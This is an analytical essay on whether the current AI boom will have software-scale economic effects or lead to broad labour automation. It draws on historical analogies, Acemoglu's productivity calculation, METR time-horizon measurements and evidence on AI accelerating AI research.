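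Hanson also looked for signs among investors. If they expected machines to transform the economy, he said on the Future of Life Institute podcast, they would bid up the prices of the computers best suited to the new methods, the shares of companies likely to own the software, and the wages of people who could build it. The host answered that much of this was already happening. Hanson replied that even a 5 percent chance of Google becoming the pivotal company within 20 years could noticeably raise its share price, so a high price is weak evidence that investors expect a transformation. He pictured deep learning, AI, computing, technology, and the whole economy as nested circles, each inside the next. He said anyone who expects an effect on the whole economy should look for signs in the outer circles, where he saw less movement than during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

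That comparison is out of date, because the largest technology companies now plan their investments around AI. It was also never a good test for his purposes. By his own account, investors in the late 1990s showed the signs he describes, and then the market crashed. High prices are evidence that people expect a transformation, but he already believes people expect one in every boom.

He would find it harder to explain away evidence from work itself. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* he said to track GDP growth, workforce participation, and the features that predict which jobs machines take over. Those features could plausibly change first, because language models might start to automate office work that doesn't depend on the speed of equipment well before the effect was large enough to show up in national statistics.

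In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Robin Hanson proposed a market in which workers could buy assets that pay out only if machines take most jobs. He suggested that the contracts could define that outcome as a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years. He wants people to have this insurance even though he thinks they are unlikely to need it soon.

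## The view that this wave will matter about as much as software

Hanson's newer argument, that general-purpose technologies take decades to pay off, doesn't depend on a bust. AI could improve every year and firms could keep buying it, yet in the 2040s most people might still go to work much as they do now, in an economy that has gained something like a second software industry. People reach this conclusion in different ways, all of which allow for AI to keep improving. Some point to how slowly firms reorganise around a new machine. The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the number of tasks AI would make cheaper within ten years by the saving on each, and got a small total gain. Others follow Carlota Perez, who studies how technology and finance develop together, and place AI late in the computing era.

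### Slow adoption

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades because an advance in the laboratory has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed, before it affects anyone's work. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, inventions such as new ways of training models come first. Companies then build products on them, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some things that slow it down.

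| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people take to learn |
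| Reorganisation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to firms, laws and norms |

A language model that passes the bar exam has made progress only in the first row. As Narayanan points out in his slides, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to drive on real roads to improve.

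When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in the essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor told their new supporters that they had probably misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. Their position is consistent, but it means that their view can be tested only by changes in how people work, not by benchmarks.

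They expect slow change mostly because of obstacles outside the AI itself. They say earlier technology has already captured many of the available gains, so AI seldom speeds up the parts of a job that are bottlenecks. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, competition can cancel out the gain, because if both sides in a lawsuit can write briefs twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

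Narayanan and Kapoor are less clear about how large an effect they expect in the end. They compare AI with electricity in the essay's second sentence and put their own expectations for labour near the aggressive end of economists' predictions. The slides compare it with the internet, which came to mediate most knowledge work and wiped out some professions, yet had only small effects on productivity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that the broad automation of tasks Narayanan describes would be nothing like the internet. The objection seems right, because in the slides most future work consists of specifying what AI should do and keeping control of it, a change Narayanan himself compares to the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support a software-scale effect for the next couple of decades, and they say they don't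 know what comes after.

### Electric motors and telephone operators

The electrification of factories is the standard example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach about half. He wrote that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

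The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to rows of machines. This saved a little fuel. According to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019), the large gains came when engineers put a separate motor in each machine. Shafts lose energy to friction over distance, so the old factories had to cluster their machines around the source of power. Now managers could arrange the machines in the order in which work moved through the building. But as Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, that meant redesigning the factory and all its equipment, and it took about fifty years from the invention of the motor. Owners also had little reason to scrap a steam-driven plant that still worked.

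Buteau adds in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that factories that bolted a motor onto the old system kept their shafts and belts on the books, so they had more capital than before but not much more output. Electrification could therefore make them look less productive. Productivity growth across the economy picked up only after electricity had passed the halfway mark, in the 1920s.

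Economists call the general pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign how it operates. Output drops from 100 to 90, and measured productivity falls by a tenth because statisticians count the ten people's time as a cost rather than an investment. Two years later the redesigned firm produces 120 with the same 100 people. Measured productivity jumps, but part of the gain is the return on the earlier work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would put American TFP at the end of 2017 nearly 16 percent above the official level. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran and colleagues, 2025) finds the beginnings of the same curve among manufacturers, whose productivity fell at first when they adopted AI and tended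 to recover later.

The J-curve makes early statistics hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports measurable gains in narrow tasks but only early and mixed evidence for the whole economy. One would expect this on the way down a J-curve, but also if the eventual gains were small. Kishtainy (2025) is more hopeful in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, arguing that AI's contribution is modest so far and that the full gains need new kinds of organisation, as they did with steam and electricity.

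Telephone switching took even longer to automate. Inventors had working mechanical switches in the 1880s. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not finish phasing out its switchboard operators until 1978, according to the Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024). The Richmond Fed dates the company's first fully automated office to December 1921, which is probably a stricter test of when automation began. Counting from either date, AT&T took more than half a century to finish.

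Feigenbaum and Gross concluded in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators because nearly every other activity in the business had developed around them. Dialling needed a numbering system that machines could use, new telephones in customers' homes and another way of recording calls for the bill. AT&T began to automate only after it had adapted the business and the machines to each other, and even then automatic switching paid only in its larger markets. The usual explanations for slow adoption don't fit AT&T, which had plenty of capital, knew about the technology and made much of its own equipment. It also had a great deal to save, since by the 1920s its operators were connecting more than 60 million calls a day by hand.

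Small independent companies, mostly in country towns, had automated well before AT&T did, presumably because they had less to rearrange. AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies* applies the lesson to AI, arguing that adoption depends on how a technology fits into the rest of a firm as well as on whether it is cheaper. If so, the fastest adopters of AI may be young firms with few existing procedures, and their growth could change the economy more than old firms' adoption of AI.

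The effect on workers also fits the software-scale view. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared American cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times. Most operator jobs disappeared, but the young women who would otherwise have taken them found office and service work instead, and young women's overall employment rate stayed about the same. Existing operators did worse, and ten years later they were more likely to have lower-paid work or no job.

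### Does AI get round these delays?

Andrew McAfee raised the obvious objection that AI arrives over the internet. People already own the phones and computers they need to use ChatGPT, and their homes don't need new wiring. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and bringing it to the rest required building power stations and stringing cables.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that access to a product is not the same as use. They said the widely shared chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months counts curious people trying something famous, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 percent of American adults use generative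 AI, but it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes adoption *feel* faster, because people now have to decide about each new capability as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, people could put off thinking about the internet until they could afford a computer.

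Quick access may shorten the early stages more than "slightly", since building wires and power stations accounted for much of electricity's delay. But the factories that replaced a steam engine with one big motor already had electricity, and for years they used it badly. That phase is the better comparison for a firm that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else, and quick access does not shorten it.

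One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples counts against them, though. They say that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of thinking models because it chose automatically when to use one. OpenAI achieved this with a single release, without waiting for users to learn to pick the right model from a menu. Some of the barriers in the early-use stage are therefore problems that a better product can solve, and better products can arrive as fast as software updates.

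AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using ordinary software, raise a harder problem for the argument. AT&T had to reorganise because its switch could do only one part of an operator's job. A machine that could work the old switchboard, talk to callers, plug in the cables and note the charge would not have needed a new numbering system or new telephones. An agent that can read the same emails and fill in the same forms as a clerk could likewise replace the clerk in an office that had not reorganised. Agents might also do some of the reorganising, for instance by rewriting the programs that connect one department's records to another's.

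How much time this would save depends on what causes the delay. Suppose adoption takes 30 years, with ten for people to learn what the technology is good for, ten to redesign firms, and ten to change laws and settle who is liable for mistakes. If agents cut the redesign to one year, adoption still takes 21. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that agents can't shorten most of the delay. They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, because a better design doesn't remove obstacles outside the machine, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Nobody has measured how real delays divide up. Until agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised, offices will also still have to reorganise around checking their work.

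Even critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay tend to accept its view of the near future. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay that appeared on the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens wrote that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But oliviahelens objects to concluding from this that AI is like past technologies, because a transformation can also begin gradually. The objection is sound. Like Hanson's argument about adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor's leaves open how much work AI could eventually automate.

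### Acemoglu's ten-year calculation

Acemoglu, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, tried to put a number on the next decade. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) starts from a rule that economists call Hulten's theorem. When part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, the gain to the whole is roughly the size of that part multiplied by the saving:

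*TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI makes cheaper × average cost saving on those tasks*

If a task accounts for 2 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains about 0.2 percent. Acemoglu took the numbers for this formula from other researchers' studies.

1. **Exposed tasks: 19.9 percent.** A task is "exposed" if AI could make it substantially faster without lowering its quality. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had human raters and GPT-4 judge this for thousands of tasks from American job descriptions. Acemoglu weighted the results by pay.
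2. **Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years: 23 percent.** Svanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked out what it would cost firms to build computer-vision systems for tasks such as inspecting goods. The systems would have paid for themselves on tasks with 23 percent of the relevant wages. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent leaves about 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. **Labour cost saved on each task: 27 percent.** This is the average from two experiments with AI assistants, one on writing and one on customer support.
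4. **Total cost saved on each task: about 14.4 percent.** Labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, and AI does not reduce the rest.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a total TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent. GDP would rise more, by roughly 1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because firms would also invest more. In the American economy of 2024, 0.66 percent of GDP was about $190 billion a year, well under a third of what businesses invested in software, so if Acemoglu is right, "software-scale" is an overestimate for the first ten years.

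Changing one input at a time, with the others held at his values, shows where the small number comes from.

| Change to the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| Exposed tasks rise from 19.9% to 40% | 1.3% |
| Every task is exposed | 3.3% |
| Share worth automating rises from 23% to 50% | 1.4% |
| Every exposed task is worth automating | 2.9% |
| Labour saving rises from 27% to 50% | 1.2% |
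| AI does the affected tasks with no labour at all | 2.4% |
| All three inputs double | 5.3% |

No single correction to Acemoglu's estimate, even taken to its logical limit, brings it close to an economic transformation. For the true figure to be ten times larger, he must have been wrong about several things at once. He could have been, because the inputs probably move together. A more capable model can do more tasks and saves more time on each, which makes more of them worth automating. But Hulten's theorem is a poor approximation for very large changes, so the formula can't be used to predict what would happen if machines took over half of all work.

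The 23 percent is the most doubtful input. A firm that wanted a vision system in 2023 often had to collect its own images and pay engineers to train a model, so the system paid off only where many workers did the same task. Language models spare firms that expense, which also weakens Hanson's analogy with pipes. A figure from computer vision therefore probably understates how many language tasks are worth automating. On the other hand, the costs behind the 23 percent were estimated one task at a time, so they leave out much of the trouble that AT&T had.

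Critics more often attack the exposure figure, because the raters judged AI as it stood in early 2023. But using a higher estimate from Eloundou and colleagues would raise Acemoglu's result only to between 1.6 and 1.9 percent. That estimate, 47 to 56 percent of tasks, assumes that developers build extra software around the models. The age of the experiments on time saved may matter more. Both tested assistants that helped a person do a task, and an agent that finishes the task alone would save most of the labour, minus the time somebody spends checking it. Acemoglu also left out new products and any large speed-up in science, because he thought neither would add much within ten years.

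Researchers have since repeated the calculation with different inputs. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI could substantially affect tasks worth about 40 percent of GDP. It forecast that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by nearly 3 percent by 2055. Filippucci and colleagues (2025), at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, assumed more exposure to AI and wider adoption than Acemoglu did. In *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*, they estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, or 4 to 14 percent over a decade.

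Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, got the highest figure. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), it had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without help. The typical saving was about 80 percent, three times what Acemoglu assumed, and it implied 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year if the whole economy took up existing models within ten years. In January 2026 Anthropic cut that to about 1 point after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. The estimate leaves out time that people spend checking and correcting the results after the conversation, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number. (Labour productivity also normally rises by more than TFP, because workers get more equipment, so the later figures overstate the gap with Acemoglu's.)

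American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the two decades before 1995 and by around 3 percent a year in the decade after, and economists credit much of the difference to computers. By that benchmark, the newer estimates run from less than software's contribution to about what computers added in their best decade. None comes close to the effect of broad automation. But each is an estimate of what AI of roughly its own date would do once people had adopted it, and Anthropic explicitly assumes that the models stop improving. That is a strange assumption for a 2035 forecast, and it makes even the highest estimate a poor guide to what better models could do.

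### AI as the last stage of the computing era

Perez argues from history and makes no task-by-task estimates. In her model, the economy develops in long surges, each beginning with a cluster of related technologies that usually includes a cheap input everyone can use, new products and new infrastructure. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) counts five surges: the industrial revolution from the 1770s, steam and railways from the 1830s, steel and electricity from the 1870s, oil, cars and mass production from the 1910s, and information and communications technology from the 1970s.

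In the first half of a surge, investors pay for new infrastructure amid heavy speculation, and many lose their money in a crash. In the second half, companies with customers and workable business models spread the technology through the rest of the economy, until they run out of room to grow and become ordinary businesses. A whole surge is supposed to take 50 or 60 years, which would put the end of the computing surge in the 2020s or early 2030s. That estimate is rough, because the gaps between Perez's starting dates for the surges are about 60, 40, 40 and 60 years.

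Perez sees AI as a continuation of the computing and internet revolution, not the start of a sixth surge (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). She argues that AI can't run without the internet and powerful microprocessors and that, like them, it mechanises mental work. She compares it with plastics, which arrived partway through the age of mass production in the 1930s, spread into every industry, displaced many skills and ruined several countries that had exported natural materials. She calls plastics a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution, because she doesn't think any single technology can be one.

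Andrew Curry took this further in April 2026 in an essay on his blog, *AI could be the end of the digital wave, not the next big thing*. Curry works for the School of International Futures in London, according to Resilience's *Andrew Curry*, an author profile. He had made much the same case in his newsletter the summer before, in Just Two Things' *10 July 2025. AI* (2025), drawing on Nicolas Colin, whom the podcast Hidden Forces introduces as a former French Treasury official and co-founder of a start-up accelerator. daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave*, a summary of the 2026 essay, lists the three signs that Curry takes from Colin:

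- Funding for start-ups collapsed in 2022, perhaps for good, because the promising ideas had become obvious to large companies too.
- The breakthroughs in AI came from organisations with enormous amounts of capital, such as OpenAI with Microsoft behind it, and not from somebody's garage.
- Digital technology has already reached most of the sectors where it plausibly works.

Colin compares AI with lean production, the set of methods that made mass production more efficient in the 1970s and prolonged its dominance. Curry compares AI with the British motorways and ring roads of the same period, which came at the end of the age of the car. They made out-of-town superstores and long-distance logistics possible, which changed how people shopped and where firms put their warehouses. But Curry argues that such late technologies earn normal returns, not the increasing returns that investors in AI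 seem to be counting on.

The signs that the surge is ending are weaker than they look. Start-up funding collapsed in 2022, but investors have since put record sums into young AI companies. Heavy spending doesn't show that a surge is ending either, because it can also come early, as it did when British investors poured money into railways in the 1840s. Curry also notes that people usually recognise a surge's decisive invention only in hindsight, whereas ChatGPT's arrival was highly visible. But the decisive step may have been an earlier one that few people outside the field noticed, perhaps in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. The essay also cites a survey in which only 8 percent of people would pay for AI voluntarily, but sales since then suggest that the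 survey is a poor guide to demand.

The third sign conflicts with another part of the same argument. Colin suggests that healthcare, education, construction and government may lie beyond the natural limits of computing, but he also says that AI is bringing computing into sectors that had resisted it. If AI succeeds there, those limits were never natural, and these sectors make up a very large part of any rich economy.

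Perez and her followers disagree somewhat about how far the computing revolution has progressed. In 2024 she wrote that it was still in the middle of its diffusion, close to a golden age that better public policy could bring about. Colin thinks it has reached maturity. Burnett (2026), in the personal newsletter *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, uses the same model and concludes that AI is the core of a new surge. That reading is plausible, since cheap machine reasoning could count as the new input that everyone can use, and data centres as the new infrastructure. The model does little to settle the question when three careful readers can use it to reach three different answers.

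Even agreement that AI belongs to the current technological revolution would not settle how large its effects will be, because a technology that arrives late in its era can still take over a great deal of work. Perez classes electricity with plastics, as one technology within a larger revolution that depended on cheap steel, yet electricity transformed factories, cities and homes. She also treats steel and electricity as forerunners of the surges that followed them, and thinks AI might prepare the way for a sixth.

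## The view that this wave will run on to machines that replace human labour

Some forecasters think calculations like Acemoglu's leave out the most important feature of the present boom, which is that AI has begun to help people build better AI. They argue that if this help keeps growing, companies could build machines that can do every job before this boom ends, without needing a later boom to supply some missing idea.

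Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known version of the argument with three co-authors in April 2025. In their scenario, *AI 2027*, an AI company automates its programming early in 2027, then its research, and by the end of that year has systems better than the best people at every mental task. Their own central estimates were somewhat later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and he called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both companies gain if investors believe them, though calling for a slowdown seems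 unlikely to impress investors.

### From longer tasks to robots

The argument has four steps.

1. Companies train models with more computing power, or compute, and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The models learn to complete longer tasks.
2. Once a model can complete tasks that take a person days or weeks, an AI company hands it much of the research: writing the code, running the experiments and eventually choosing them. The company can run thousands of copies at once.
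3. Faster research removes the gaps that remain, such as poor judgement or needing too many examples to learn something new.
4. The same systems design robots, write the software that controls them and plan the factories that build them.

These forecasters don't think a separate boom is necessary because of the third step. They expect automated researchers to work out how to supply any ability that AI still lacks. The robots would take longer because factories have to build them. If factories had already made a million robots that could each replace a worker, and the total then doubled every year, matching the 163 million American jobs of 2019 would take a little over seven years.

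There is a lot of evidence that AI is completing longer tasks, and a growing amount that it speeds up AI research. There is very little on whether faster research would close the remaining gaps.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

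A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first tested it. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

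In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, GPT-5 about three and a half hours that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes in November. METR got three different doubling times from its data, depending on where it started counting:

- 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds up to seven months;
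- 131 days since 2023;
- 89 days since 2024.

A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

The 89-day figure is useful because it describes models trained by current methods. But it rests on the fewest models, and it is the only one of the three doubling times for which METR gives no margin of error. The growth since 2024 may also include a one-time gain. Companies used little reinforcement learning before then, so they could increase it very quickly. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent of its training compute, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold even if the total stays the same, but the company can do that only once.

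Fithian (2026) gives another reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement in a model can therefore lengthen its time horizon a lot within that range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so part of the fast growth since 2024 came from this easier range. That doesn't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), which are both above that range.

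The trend also holds up when people change METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in an April 2026 update to their forecast. The evidence seems to best support a doubling time of about four months.

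### When AI could do a month's work

Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and the horizon at 80 percent success is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026, which included a correction METR made in March. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours at 50 percent and 49 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had about 12 hours and 70 minutes. Extending the same curve would put its 90 percent horizon at only about 18 minutes. METR says that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, which would mean that the demand for reliability delays automation but does not permanently prevent it. Between those two Claude models, though, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by less than half.

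We can use these figures to estimate when AI might do a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. That is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings, which would take 338 days at 89 days each or 745 days at 196 days each. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Doubling time | Month-long task, 50% success | Month-long task, 80% success | Year-long task, 80% success |
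|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

The choice of doubling time changes the projected date for the month-long task by 13 months at 50 percent success and by just over two years at 80 percent. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which adds another ten months of uncertainty even with the fast doubling time. Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

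The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks both easier and harder than a model's limit to locate it, and the best models now complete nearly everything in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, so the trend became hard to follow at about the point where it began to matter for whole jobs.

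Even a perfectly measured horizon would exaggerate what AI can do in an office. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. METR also found that models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

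Kokotajlo and Lifland know this. Their group called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Their forecast depends most on the horizon for AI research, which is close to what METR measures.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies' use of their own products is the easiest thing to measure. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before early 2025, and each person there produces eight times as much code. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. But programmers with AI can easily write more code than they need, and spending doesn't measure what the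 research produces.

Anthropic has also published an automation index rating how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Anthropic's own threshold for this is AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it wrote that it had plausibly passed two overall.

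Then Anthropic let METR look at its internal data for 11 weeks, and in November METR reported a different conclusion. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, which usually means AI improving AI), METR judged overall that the pace had doubled on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased training compute faster. A burst of hiring, new data or one big discovery could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of it.

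That makes Anthropic's August statement largely out of date. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's formal *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it only plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it. The result also surprised people who study the question. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that the METR team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

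Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence for acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released, since scores for the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

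Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. Those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. There is good reason to discount this estimate. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI makes 55 percent of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes about twice as fast. Even if that 55 percent took no time, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

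Judgement about what to work on may make up a large part of the other 45 percent. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. METR's results were less impressive in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated its tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

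METR ran an earlier experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train as fast as possible. In 82 steps, they had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1 percent of improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from an already highly optimised version. For $10,000, people would have gained about 4 percent. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, but buying more robots of the same height doesn't bring down the ones at the top.

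### When the feedback sustains itself

For the forecast to hold, each model must speed up work on the next, so that the pace of research keeps rising rather than doubling only once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to accelerate without more staff or chips.

Ideas get harder to find, so as AI algorithms have become three times as efficient, needing a third of the compute for the same result, companies have needed roughly three times the research effort to keep improving at the same pace. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model that scores 7 points higher triples a company's research effort, the pace therefore holds steady without more people or chips. Progress accelerates by itself if the increase in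 research effort is larger, and slows if it is smaller, unless the company keeps adding people and chips. The threshold is about a 15 percent increase in research effort per point.

In symbols, the condition is

*return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1*

and Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1 and the last at 6.5, which leaves 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the middle one.

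To set an upper limit on the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not clearly made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, well short of 15 percent. At that rate, a model 7 points better would less than double research effort.

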